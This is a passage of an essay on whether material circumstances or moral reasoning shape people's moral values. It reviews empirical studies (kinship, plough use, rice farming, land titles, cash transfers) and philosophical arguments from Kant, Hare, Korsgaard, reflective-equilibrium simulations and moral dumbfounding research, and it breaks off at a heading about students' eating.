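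The 1 percent in the last row is so low partly because of the sample. Only about 27,000 of the respondents were immigrants. The rest had the same kinship score as other natives of their country, so kinship could not explain any differences between them. Similarly, wage labour explained none of the differences between villages in the invented region where every village had it. Still, most of the variation in moral values is between people with the same kinship background, and the kinship score cannot explain that variation.

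Enke describes kinship and values as evolving together, and did not set out to show that kinship causes values. There is also a case for causation in the opposite direction. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose classification of kinship Enke followed, argues that the medieval Western Church broke up Europe's clans by forbidding cousins to marry. If he is right, a religious doctrine changed the social structure, which then changed people's values.

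Economic life seems to affect kinship. Peoples who farmed had tighter kinship than peoples who hunted and gathered, and the link between loose kinship and high income appeared only with the Industrial Revolution. Kinship was therefore loose, then tight, and then loose again in the countries that industrialised. Enke used different evidence from Morris, but this pattern roughly matches Morris's sequence of equality, hierarchy and equality.

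Enke also reports many results about trust and conduct. In experiments in 23 countries, people from countries with tight kinship lied more to win money from an experimenter. Children of immigrants in Europe trusted people in general less if their parents came from such countries, even though the children had grown up elsewhere, so families probably pass something on. But trust is mostly an expectation about how others will behave, and a person can distrust strangers and still believe it is wrong to cheat them.

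The economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn used the same atlas in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013) to test an idea from another economist, Ester Boserup. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, while women can farm with a hoe about as well as men. Boserup thought the plough had therefore made fieldwork a man's job, and that people came to see the home as a woman's natural place. Alesina and his co-authors found that where people's ancestors used the plough, fewer women now work outside the home, and more people agree that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The second finding is about a moral belief, whereas the first might only reflect taxes or a lack of nurseries.

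Societies that already wanted women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To address this, the three economists predicted plough use from crop conditions alone. Ploughing helps farmers grow wheat, barley and rye much more than it helps them grow sorghum or millet. Soil and climate largely determine which of these crops will grow, and beliefs about women cannot affect the climate. The pattern still held. It also held when they compared children of immigrants who had grown up in the same country. The crop-based result could be wrong, though, if soil and climate also affected gender roles in other ways. For example, good wheat land may have supported larger estates or stronger states, which could have affected women's position too.

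More generally, the economist Morgan Kelly argues that researchers who link the distant past to the present often mistake the effects of geography for those of history. Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, language, religion and much else, so a map of almost any old custom will tend to match a map of almost any modern attitude in some region. Fifty neighbouring countries with the same custom and the same attitude may amount to only a few independent pieces of evidence.

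Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrated the problem with 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome" that were unrelated to each other, but nearby towns had similar values of each. Researchers usually call a relationship statistically significant if the estimate is at least about twice its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Chance alone should produce an estimate that large about 5 percent of the time. In the simulations, 38 percent of estimates were that large, and 8 percent were more than four times their standard error.

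Conley and Kelly then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 published studies. Allowing for broad regional differences was enough to make 11 of the results statistically insignificant. With their full method, only two were significant at the 5 percent level and two more at 10 percent. In about two-thirds of the studies, the relationship ran the opposite way in at least one part of the map. Conley and Kelly do not claim to have refuted any particular study, and they point out that a statistically insignificant effect may still exist. In their view, the available data are not enough to determine how much these historical causes matter.

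Enke's comparison of countries is vulnerable to this criticism. When he adjusts for the most factors, including differences between continents, his estimate for loyalty is only slightly more than twice its standard error, and that standard error does not allow for the resemblance between neighbouring countries. His estimate for individuals is over six times its standard error, but that calculation treats each country of birth as separate evidence, although Pakistan and Afghanistan may share much more than their kinship systems. The plough study's use of crop conditions has the same problem, because soil and climate also vary gradually across the map.

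One way around the problem is to study people whom somebody else assigned to a way of life. In the 1950s, the Chinese government set up two very similar state farms, one growing rice and the other wheat. Psychologists have proposed that growing rice makes people more collectivist (more oriented towards their group). According to *Social Class Linked to Collectivism in Rice Cultures*, an article on a scientific publisher's research blog, rice took twice the labour of crops such as wheat, so farmers exchanged labour. They also had to share water and maintain canals together. Families growing wheat could manage more by themselves.

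Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, compared farmers on the two farms. The government had decided who would go where, so collectivist people are unlikely to have chosen to grow rice. When farmers drew themselves and their friends as circles, the rice farmers drew themselves smaller, relative to their friends, than the wheat farmers did. The rice farmers also showed more loyalty to a friend over a stranger in a test that asked how they would treat a friend who had lied in a business deal and cost them money. They also grouped objects more often by how they are used together, such as a rabbit with a carrot rather than with a dog. Rice News Today reports that they did so 90 percent of the time, but also that farmers struggled with tests designed for college students, which makes the statistical results less certain.

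Only the business deal comes close to a moral question, since it is about whether a friend deserves better treatment than a stranger who does the same thing. The size of a circle may have nothing to do with what anyone thinks is right. There were also only two farms, so something else that differed between them, such as their first managers' ideas about discipline, could have produced the same differences. Interviewing more farmers on each farm would not rule this out.

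Rice farming may also have different effects in different settings. Talhelm and Oishi (2018), in *How Rice Farming Shaped Culture in Southern China*, deny that it automatically leads to collectivism. Richer people are usually more individualist, because they rely less on others, but in Japan the pattern is reversed. According to the research blog, Japan's history of rice farming may be the reason, in which case the effect of wealth on people's values depends on what their ancestors grew.

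### Change within one life

A natural experiment in Argentina comes closer to Marx's concern with ownership. In 1981, squatters occupied land in a poor suburb of Buenos Aires. Three years later, a law expropriated the owners so that the squatters could have legal titles. As Galiani and Schargrodsky explain in *Property Rights for the Poor*, some owners accepted the government's compensation, and the squatters on their land received titles. Other owners disputed the amount in Argentina's slow courts, which left the squatters on their land waiting. Which squatters got titles therefore depended on decisions landowners made years after the squatters had settled.

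*The Formation of Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2007) reports a survey of both groups' beliefs. Those with land titles were more likely to think that money is important for happiness and that a person can succeed without the support of a large group. They also scored 20 percent higher on an index of pro-market beliefs, which put them roughly level with the general population of Buenos Aires, although their lives were much harder.

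Reverse causation is unlikely here, since a squatter's belief in markets could not make a stranger settle a lawsuit. It is less clear that the squatters' moral values changed. Whether people can succeed on their own is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between the two groups. A family that owns its house can improve it without fear of losing it, so if it decides that individual effort brings success, it may just be drawing a sensible conclusion from its own case. Such beliefs often affect what people think is fair, because someone who thinks that effort brings success is more likely to blame the poor for their poverty. But the squatters could have kept the same principle, such as that people should have what they earn, and changed their minds only about who earns what.

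The same three economists later studied opinions about the privatisation of a water company in *Reality versus propaganda in the formation of beliefs about privatization*. They report that people who had gained access to water through the company's investments rated its privatisation 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale. Showing people government propaganda against privatisation almost cancelled that gain, though there was also evidence that the propaganda worked less well on people who had seen the investments. The study concerns an opinion about one policy, and propaganda is a poor substitute for moral argument.

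Income has little to do with which moral values Americans hold, but in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025) argue that it affects how much weight people give to their values when they vote. They surveyed 1,198 Americans, including about 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans. Each respondent divided 100 points among ten political issues according to how much each issue would affect their vote. Five were social issues, such as abortion and immigration, and five were economic, such as health care and the minimum wage.

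People in households earning at least $150,000 gave each social issue about 1.1 points (13 percent) more than people earning under $10,000. Across the five social issues, the difference was between five and six points out of 100. Religion made a larger difference, with the most religious respondents giving each issue about three points more than the least religious. In two larger datasets, the correlations between income and moral conservatism were −0.04 and 0.06, so income accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in moral conservatism.

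A moral commitment involves being disposed to act on a belief as well as holding it, so income could change people's commitments without changing their beliefs. For example, a poor voter and a rich voter might both think abortion is wrong, but only the rich one votes on that basis. However, Enke and colleagues' division of the issues leaves out some moral concerns. A cleaner who votes for a higher minimum wage may want more money, or may think that nobody who works full time should be poor, but the vote counts as economic in the survey either way. The finding is also a correlation. People who care a great deal about social issues may have had an education that led to better-paid jobs, although the result held after adjusting for college degrees.

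*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, by Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, reports on an experiment in which a non-profit organisation gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Recipients of the larger sum were chosen at random, so neither earlier beliefs nor upbringing can explain a difference between the groups.

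Recipients' political preferences mostly stayed the same. In ordinary surveys, Americans with higher incomes are more conservative on economic questions, but Broockman and colleagues could rule out an effect of the money as large as that relationship would suggest. Recipients felt slightly warmer towards other racial groups, by about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. This is not clear support for Buchanan and Powell, because recipients also felt warmer towards their own group, and the researchers think recipients may simply have been in a better mood. There was also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

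The payments raised household income by less than the amount paid out. OpenResearch, which ran the study, reports in its *Key Findings* that in the third year recipients' households earned about $5,300 less than control households, excluding the payments. With the payments included, they had about $57,700, roughly 12 percent more than the control group's $51,600. The recipients also knew that the payments would end.

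The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few years of extra money will not change an adult's politics. It is weaker evidence about moral values, which the researchers covered only in part, and weaker still about class. A warehouse worker who receives $1,000 a month still works for the same employer and owns no more of the business. The squatters in Buenos Aires became owners, which may be one reason their beliefs differed more. Age may be another. OpenResearch cites earlier findings that many political beliefs form early in life and then change little. If moral beliefs are similar, testing the influence of income would require giving money to parents and questioning their children twenty years later.

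## What consistency requires and how much it can settle

Circumstances account for only part of the variation in moral values, so reasoning may account for some of the rest. How much depends on how many different moral codes can be held consistently. If there were only one, careful reasoners would eventually agree, wherever they had grown up. Kant thought that anyone could use reason alone to work out which principles to reject, and he offered a test for doing so.

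### Kant's deposit and Hegel's objection

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagines a man whose maxim, or personal principle of action, is to increase his fortune by every safe means. Someone who left a deposit with him has died, leaving no written record of it. The man could keep the money by denying that he received it. Kant asks whether the maxim could be a law for everyone, which in this case would allow anyone to deny a deposit that nobody can prove. He concludes that the law would destroy itself, because people would stop making deposits.

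This test requires more than treating like cases alike. The man could do that by agreeing that anyone else in his position may keep the money too. Kant also requires him to be able to want a world in which everyone acts as he does.

G. W. F. Hegel objected, in an essay on natural law (1802–03), that a world without deposits would not be contradictory. In the *Philosophy of Right* he made the same point about property in general. Stealing contradicts the institution of property, but that counts against stealing only if the institution ought to exist, and Kant's test does not show that it should. A communist could accept everything Kant says about the deposit and reply that it would be better to have a society without deposits, like the one in which Engels expected people to laugh at the commandment against theft.

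Korsgaard defended Kant in a 1985 article by arguing that the contradiction lies between the universal law and the man's own purpose. He wants to get rich by denying that he was given a deposit, which works only while people trust each other enough to make deposits. If everyone did the same, people would stop making deposits and his method would no longer be available. Hegel's world without deposits is possible, but the embezzler can't want to live in it, because he depends on other people not doing what he does.

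That seems to answer Hegel in the embezzler's case. But a revolutionary who denies the deposit in order to destroy the banking system would get what he wants if everyone copied him. The test therefore rules out exploiting a practice that one needs others to keep up, but it doesn't settle whether the practice should exist. A materialist could accept this result and hold that economic life explains why a society has deposits, while consistency explains what is wrong with cheating on them.

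Korsgaard admits that her reading has more trouble with violence. A deposit exists only because people recognise it, but a blow to the head would still work if everyone used violence. Some innocent plans also fail the test. A woman who goes to the market at dawn to avoid the crowd wrongs nobody, but she would find a crowd there if everyone did the same.

The verdict also depends on how the man describes his action. If his maxim mentions the exact sum and the owner's date of birth, everyone could adopt it and people would still make deposits. Kantians reply that he has to test the maxim he really acts on, and that he would obviously have kept a different sum too. This reply rules out the contrived maxim, but not a narrow principle that someone sincerely holds, such as the planter's belief that only non-Christians may be enslaved.

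### A materialist reading of Kant

Max Horkheimer, who directed the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, thought that Kant had accurately described a conflict in people's minds but mistaken its source. In *Materialism and Morality* (1933), he explains that people in a market economy pursue their own profit and, in doing so, happen to produce what others need. Nobody plans the whole or can see how far their own work helps or harms other people. They therefore experience the general interest only as a vague demand of conscience that opposes their own interest, and they cannot reliably work out what it requires. Kant thought that a better society could reconcile duty with happiness, but he pictured a society in which people still pursued separate private ends. Horkheimer thought that the conflict was specific to one kind of economy and would fade only as that economy did.

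Horkheimer also disputes the examples in Kant's *Groundwork*. Kant claims that a rich man with a talent cannot want everyone to leave their talents undeveloped. Horkheimer replies that a man who enters a competitive market with his talent has to hope that others won't develop theirs. Kant also claims that a rich man cannot want a world without charity, since he may need help himself one day. Horkheimer thinks that a rich man who considers what is good for society will sincerely declare that large gifts do harm, while a beggar will conclude the opposite. On larger questions such as wages, he expects each social group to have its own opinion about what is fit to be a universal law.

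He gives no evidence for that last claim, though a survey could test it. Even if it is true, the rich man and the beggar may disagree mainly about whether large gifts leave people worse off in the long run, which is a factual question. They could share a moral principle and apply Kant's test in the same way. Class would then be affecting their beliefs about how the world works, as land titles may have done among the squatters of Buenos Aires.

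Horkheimer treats morality as more than ideology. He argues that people can act on principles fit for everyone only in a society that deliberately organises production for the benefit of all its members, so anyone who takes Kant's imperative seriously has to want a different society. Like Engels's workers, he holds the bourgeoisie to its own ideals, the freedom, equality and justice of the French Revolution. He thinks the failure of conditions to live up to these ideals was no reason to give them up.

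But he also writes that "binding moral laws do not exist" and that neither argument nor intuition can provide a foundation for morality. He regards the wish for everyone to be happy as a sentiment that needs no justification. He can explain why a factory owner might lack this sentiment, but he can't identify any mistake the owner has made.

### The creditor and the fanatic

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare tried to identify such a mistake using only the facts, what people want and the logic of the word "ought". Elstein's *Prescriptions and Universalizability* describes Hare's scheme as combining Kantianism, utilitarianism and expressivism. Utilitarianism holds that people should do whatever produces the most good overall, and expressivism holds that moral judgments express attitudes instead of describing facts. Elstein defends the ambitious view that each of the three depends on the others.

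Hare's best-known example comes from *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to have their debtors imprisoned. B wonders whether he ought to have A imprisoned. If he says he ought to, universalizability commits him to saying that any creditor in the same position ought to do the same, and C is in that position. Hare also thinks that a sincere "ought" is a prescription, so B would have to accept the instruction "let C put me in prison". B doesn't want to go to prison, so he can't accept that instruction and has to give up the claim that he ought to have A imprisoned.

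B's own debt makes the problem easier for him to see, but the argument does not depend on it. A universal principle covers imaginary cases as well as real ones, so a creditor who owes nothing still has to ask what he would prescribe if he were in A's place and wanted what A wants.

Hare acknowledged that B can avoid the argument by having A imprisoned without claiming that he ought to, or that it is right. The argument limits what B can say about his conduct, and it limits the conduct only if B cares about being able to justify it. But if B avoids the argument this way, he can't consistently claim that C is wronging him when C sends the bailiffs.

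The fanatic is a harder case, because he accepts the consequences of his moral judgment even for himself. Hare imagines a Nazi who believes that all Jews ought to die, and who then learns that he is of Jewish descent. Most people in that position would abandon the principle. The fanatic replies that he and his family ought to die too. Hare admitted in 1963 that his argument could not refute such people, and he took comfort in thinking that there are few of them.

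In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that even the fanatic would have to change his mind. He claimed that a person who fully understands what his victims are going through acquires an equally strong wish not to suffer as they do if he were in their place. The fanatic then has to weigh his ideal against the combined wishes of all his victims, and hardly anyone's ideal is strong enough to outweigh them. But the fanatic thinks his ideal is correct, not just one preference among millions, and he may see no reason to drop it because it is outnumbered. Adding up everyone's wishes on equal terms looks like a moral principle in its own right, which someone could reject without misusing the word "ought".

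Peter Singer, who studied under Hare, gave reasoning a larger part in history. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he starts with a small group whose members have to defend their conduct to each other. A hunter who wants a larger share of the meat will not persuade anyone by saying that it is for him. He has to offer a reason the others could accept, such as that he did most of the hunting, and next week the same reason may favour somebody else. He learns to see his own interests as one set among many in the group. He can then notice that his group is also one among many, and ask why its interests should count for more than those of other groups. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which can carry people further than they meant to go. He thinks it leads to equal consideration for every being that can suffer, including animals.

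The hunter first has to give reasons because he needs to persuade the people he lives with. He may never have to persuade the people across the river, so that pressure may be missing when it comes to extending his concern to them. Someone can also consistently stop short of impartial concern by holding, as with Enke's communal values, that everyone should put their own people first. Singer would ask for an impartial defence of that rule, for example that children do better when parents look after their own. But a person who values loyalty for its own sake will not agree that the rule needs one. Singer could still be right that reasoning usually widens people's concern, which is a question for psychological experiments.

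### Counting consistent codes

Consistency alone can leave many moral codes open. Suppose a town has to decide who may vote. It has landowners, shopkeepers, tenant farmers, labourers and servants, with men and women in each occupation. That makes ten groups, and a yes-or-no judgment about each gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible codes, none of which contains a contradiction.

Now suppose the townspeople agree that sex is not a relevant difference. They have to treat female landowners like male landowners, female shopkeepers like male shopkeepers, and so on. Each of these five requirements halves the number of codes, which leaves 32. Consistency has ruled out almost 97 percent of the original codes. But the remaining 32 include one in which everyone votes, one in which only landowners do and one in which nobody does, so the child from the mill town and the child from the landed estate can both find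 a code that suits them.

Four more demands, to treat the five occupations alike, would leave two codes, one in which everyone votes and one in which nobody does. In general, ten judgments and *k* independent demands leave 2¹⁰⁻ᵏ codes, where a demand is independent if it does not follow from the others. Demands of this kind can never reduce the number to one, because reversing every judgment in a code that treats like cases alike produces another code that also treats them alike.

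A single fixed judgment is enough to choose between the last two. If nobody in the town is willing to deny male landowners the vote, then everyone must have it. This is why arguments from consistency can be so effective against people who have already committed themselves to something, as the bourgeoisie had to equality. But the town's confidence that male landowners may vote came from something other than consistency, perhaps tradition, the landowners' power or some other argument.

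The count also depends on the townspeople agreeing on which cases are alike. The man who grew up on the estate may say that landowners have a greater stake in the town's future than labourers, who can leave. He is not being inconsistent, because he has named a difference that he considers relevant. His opponents can ask whether he would also take the vote away from a landowner whose debts exceed the value of his land, or give it to a labourer with six children in the local school. If he refuses, he needs another difference. After enough such questions, his principle may have so many exceptions that only people who already wanted its conclusion would believe it, but it would still be consistent. To show that owning land is irrelevant to voting, his opponents need a moral argument about what voting is for.

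People can also remove an inconsistency in either direction. A town that lets male shopkeepers vote but not female ones can give the vote to the women or take it away from the men. In the 1960s, after the courts had ruled against segregation in its public facilities, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools so that Black and white residents would not swim together. The US Supreme Court allowed this in 1971, on the grounds that the closure affected both groups alike. A man who notices that he condemns cruelty to dogs but not to pigs may start to care about pigs, or he may decide he has been sentimental about dogs.

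More elaborate theories face the same difficulty. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) gives utilitarianism as a clear example of a coherent moral theory, because its single principle resolves every conflict within it. But the article adds that a theory can meet all the requirements of coherence without producing any moral judgments that people find attractive. Philosophers who want a believable theory therefore tend to start from judgments that people already make.

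### Adjusting judgments and principles to each other

Reflective equilibrium is the state that people reach by adjusting their judgments and principles to each other until the two agree. According to Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman first proposed this method as a way to justify rules of inference. Rawls later named it and used it to defend his principles of justice. The judgments can be general as well as about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's view that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality". Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, attribute the method's popularity to how well it fits the way many philosophers are already inclined to work.

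Critics complained that the method was too vague to assess. In response, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model that a computer can run. An imaginary person, the agent, has a set of commitments and a theory, which is a set of principles. The theory has to be fully consistent, but the commitments may contain hidden contradictions. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three criteria:

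- **Account** is how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. The score falls if a commitment contradicts the theory or does not follow from it. It falls by less if the theory implies something that the agent has not yet accepted.
- **Systematicity** is how much the theory implies relative to its number of principles. A theory with a single principle gets full marks.
- **Faithfulness** is how many of the agent's original commitments survive. Adding new ones costs nothing.

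Each criterion has a maximum score of 1. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues combine them as follows:

Total = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The agent first keeps the commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the highest total. Then it keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments with the highest total. The agent alternates these steps until neither changes anything. The process always ends, because the total never falls and there are only finitely many combinations.

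The model's example sentences have no content, but a dispute about voting can have the same logical pattern. In this dispute, the principle "every adult should have one vote" competes with "a man's votes should be in proportion to his land". The table shows what each principle implies, with a dash where it implies nothing either way.

| Judgment | One vote per adult | Votes in proportion to land |
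|---|---|---|
| Women should vote | Yes | – |
| Landless men should vote | Yes | No |
| Landowning men should vote | Yes | Yes |
| Large landowners should have more votes than small ones | No | Yes |
| The town should keep a register of landholdings | – | Yes |

Suppose a resident starts with the land principle but also believes that women, landless men and landowning men should all vote. The land principle contradicts the belief about landless men. The highest-scoring theory is one vote per adult, which implies three of the resident's four commitments. The resident then removes the contradiction by giving up the land principle.

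Giving up the land principle improves account and reduces faithfulness by the same amount, so the resident gives it up only because account has the larger weight. If faithfulness had the larger weight, the resident would keep believing the land principle while accepting a theory that contradicts it, and the process would stop there.

Another resident starts with all five judgments in the table. These judgments are consistent, since a town could let everyone vote and give extra votes to large landowners, but neither principle implies all five. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the agent first adopts the equivalent of the land principle together with a separate principle that women should vote. The resident now has to deny that landless men should vote. Next, the resident drops the principle about women, because a theory with one principle is more systematic. The theory no longer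 implies that women should vote, so the resident stops believing that too. By the model's formulas, this last step raises the total by about 0.007 through account and lowers it by about 0.006 through faithfulness.

The resident has therefore stopped believing in votes for women without meeting any argument against them. If a random choice between two equally good theories had gone the other way at the first step, the resident would have ended up supporting one vote per adult, which is an equally good end point. The same starting beliefs and rules of reasoning can therefore lead a person to either side of the dispute.

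Beisbart and colleagues could reply that their model leaves out how strongly people hold each commitment, and that this would be easy to add. A resident who was sure about votes for women could then keep that belief. They also leave open whether the method should fix the weights, whether the weights should vary by topic, or whether each person may choose them. Some philosophers object that reflective equilibrium is too conservative because people end up close to where they started. In the model, how close they end up depends on the weight given to faithfulness, which consistency cannot determine.

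### Whether different starting points converge

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the model to test whether people who start with different commitments end up agreeing. The simulations covered 13,000 randomly generated sets of logical relations among seven sentences, with two random starting points for each. Freivogel weighted account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10 because this combination was good at producing full equilibria, in which the theory implies all the agent's commitments and nothing else.

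About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, and about three-quarters of those led to exactly one. In 2,444 pairs of starting points, each member led to exactly one equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27 percent) both led to the same one. Agents with different starting points therefore usually ended up with different views, even though they reasoned by the same rules.

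Their views did become easier to combine. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if a person could hold both without contradiction. Only 7 percent of the pairs were compatible at the start, compared with 31 percent at the end. Part of this increase has little to do with agents moving closer together. Many of the random starting sets contained hidden contradictions, which made them incompatible with every other set. Some pairs will therefore become compatible once each agent has removed their own contradictions.

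Freivogel also took 30 sets of logical relations and tried every possible starting point for each. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria. This counts against the criticism that the method lets people justify anything they like, since most combinations of beliefs do not survive it. But for each of the seven sentences, some equilibrium included it and another included its negation, so somebody who reasoned correctly could still reject any single judgment.

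Much of the agreement seems to come from systematicity, the preference for simple, far-reaching theories. When Freivogel raised the weight of systematicity to 0.55 and lowered that of account to 0.35, 57 percent of pairs ended up compatible. When systematicity had a weight of only 0.10 and faithfulness had much more, 23 percent did. Preferring simple theories is reasonable in science, where they have often turned out to be correct. It is less clear why the correct moral code should be simple, and a person can hold a complicated one without contradicting themselves.

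The simulations make agreement too easy in one respect, because both agents in a pair accept the same logical relations and so never disagree about what follows from what. In real disputes, people often disagree about this because they have different beliefs about economics, religion or human nature. The simulations also make agreement too hard in another respect, because the agents never talk to each other and their starting points are random. People who grow up in the same town share many commitments before they begin to reason.

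Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) got a less encouraging result from a different model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. They guaranteed that each member of a community would reach an equilibrium and placed many constraints on how members could deliberate, but still found it surprisingly difficult for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

### The coherent Caligula

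Random starting points are mostly neither good nor evil. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a much worse one in a reply to Korsgaard. His Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, wants above all to make others suffer. He makes no mistakes of fact or logic, and his aims fit together perfectly.

The philosopher Sharon Street accepts that this Caligula would have good reason to torture people. In her view, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from the facts and the values that person already holds. Someone can still be wrong about their own reasons, as when a man who values his health above everything else thinks he has good reason to smoke. But no particular values follow from the mere fact that a person values something. In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif (2025) raises five objections to the theory and notes that it is supposed to allow for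 such mistakes without assuming any substantive values.

Street offers several replies to people who find her conclusion repugnant. Probably no human being has ever met the conditions. The real Caligula presumably also wanted to be safe and admired, and his cruelty helped to get him murdered. A perfectly coherent torturer, imagined in full detail, would seem so alien that saying he has reason to torture might no longer be shocking. His reasons are also not reasons for anyone else to put up with him, and other people have every reason to lock him up.

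Korsgaard thinks Caligula has made a mistake in his reasoning. In *The Sources of Normativity*, she argues that a person who acts for reasons has to treat their own aims as worth pursuing. Those aims matter only because a being who can reflect and choose has endorsed them, so the person has to value that capacity in themselves. Other people have the same capacity, so the person has to value it in them too.

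Caligula can accept everything except the last step. He may say that he values his own capacity to choose because it is his, and that his victims have just as much reason to value theirs. He is then applying one rule to everybody, so universalizability doesn't rule out his position. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, and that every reason a person has makes a claim on others. She argues that when a victim shouts at him to stop, Caligula understands that the victim is giving him a reason. Street could answer that Caligula understands why the victim wants him to stop, and that this is what he enjoys.

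## Experiments on whether moral arguments change people

Few people resemble Gibbard's Caligula. Most feel uncomfortable when they realise they have judged two similar cases differently, and the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar think this discomfort often leads people to change their minds. But the psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks people mostly use reasoning to defend judgments they have already made. Researchers have looked for evidence in interviews, in responses to imaginary dilemmas and in what students ate after a class on the ethics of meat.

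### Noticing that two cases are alike

Campbell and Kumar call their model consistency reasoning. May and Kumar (2018), in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, illustrate it with people who condemn cruelty to pets but eat meat from factory farms. Suppose a woman is furious with a neighbour who keeps his dog in a crate too small to turn round in, but feels nothing about the pig that became her bacon. Both reactions are quick and emotional. Then she learns how the pig lived, and the two cases seem to her alike in every respect she cares about. The mismatch between her reactions bothers her. She can revise whichever reaction she is less sure of, or look for a relevant difference, such as that people breed pigs for food. To test this difference, she imagines a dog bred for food and kept in the same crate. If that angers her too, the difference doesn't matter to her, and her reactions are still inconsistent.

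Campbell and Kumar also give a real example, from Norway under German occupation. A family was hiding Jan Baalsrud, an injured resistance fighter, and the mother thought they should hand him over, because the Germans would kill them all if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. She could see no relevant difference between the two cases, and the family decided to do all they could to save Jan. People seeking reflective equilibrium state general principles, but nobody in the family had to state one. Marius had also grown fond of Jan, so affection may partly explain the family's decision.

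Consistency alone doesn't determine which reaction people revise. But Campbell and Kumar expect people to move towards equality and concern for outsiders if they are well informed about others and live under institutions that help them reason together. Like Buchanan and Powell, they think circumstances affect how much reasoning can change people's moral views.

### People who can't say why

Haidt compares a person reasoning about morality to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. His best-known evidence comes from interviews that he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy reported in 2000. The interviewees heard about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex on a trip abroad, use two forms of birth control and come to no harm. Most said that this was wrong and began to look for reasons. If they mentioned the dangers of inbreeding, they soon had to concede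 that the birth control ruled these out. The share of interviewees who thought the siblings' behavior was acceptable rose only from 20 percent to 32 percent, even after the others had failed to justify their disapproval.

Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. In an interview with Sommers (2005), he said that some people became flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly insisted that it was just wrong. He and Björklund later reported that a distracting task increased dumbfounding but did not change people's judgments, which suggests that the judgments did not depend much on conscious thought.

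However, people may have reasons they cannot put into words. May and Kumar point out that a lot of reasoning is unconscious. A film viewer may conclude from a few glances that two characters were once lovers, without knowing how she worked it out.

The interviewees may also have doubted the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) re-examined reactions to the story and identified 14 participants who had no supporting reason for disapproval. Only three of the 14 disapproved. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis from the University of Limerick, notes that the direct evidence for dumbfounding came from a single study, the interviews of 2000.

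Even in those interviews, about one in seven of the people who disapproved at first no longer did by the end, assuming nobody moved in the other direction. Defeating someone's reasons is also different from showing them a conflict among their own judgments. May and Kumar have found in their teaching that students often react to the story with disgust, but some then notice that this reaction conflicts with their belief that consenting adults may have sex with whomever they like. Some of these students conclude that the siblings may have done nothing wrong.

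### The order of two dilemmas

Campbell and Kumar rely on experiments with trolley dilemmas to show that people reason from one case to another. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman published one of these experiments in 2012. Participants rated several actions that save five people but kill one, on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. In the "push" dilemmas, someone kills the one person through direct physical contact, for example by shoving him into the path of a runaway trolley. In the "switch" dilemmas, the one person dies as a side effect, for example because someone diverts the trolley onto his track.

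People who read a push dilemma first were more likely to rate pushing and switching the same. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024), reading the push dilemma first moved the average rating of the switch dilemma by half a point. Campbell and Kumar's explanation is that people who have just condemned the push see no relevant difference in the switch, so they judge it more harshly too. If people are surer about pushing than about switching, this would also explain why the order matters, since they would change the judgment they are less sure of.

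Rehren and Blunden doubt this explanation, because none of the experiments measured consistency reasoning and psychologists have proposed other explanations. One is that people treat the first dilemma as new evidence and update their beliefs, with some dilemmas changing beliefs more than others. Another is that the first dilemma draws attention to a particular chain of cause and effect, which people then look for in the second. Someone who has just read about a push may think more about the death of the one person when she reads about the switch, without comparing the two actions. Researchers could test Campbell and Kumar's explanation by asking participants whether they see a relevant difference between pushing and switching. If they are right, the shift should appear mainly among participants who see none.

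The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes such order effects as lapses of clear thinking, to which even professional philosophers are prone. Both descriptions could be correct, because a participant may reason consistently from the first case to the second and still reach a verdict that depends on which case came first. The imaginary resident whose view on votes for women depended on a random choice was in the same position.

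May and Kumar cite a more direct experiment by Zachary Horne and colleagues. Participants strongly endorsed the principle that people should do whatever produces the most good. They then considered a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to follow that principle. Afterwards they were less confident in the principle, and the change lasted for hours.

### What students ate after a class

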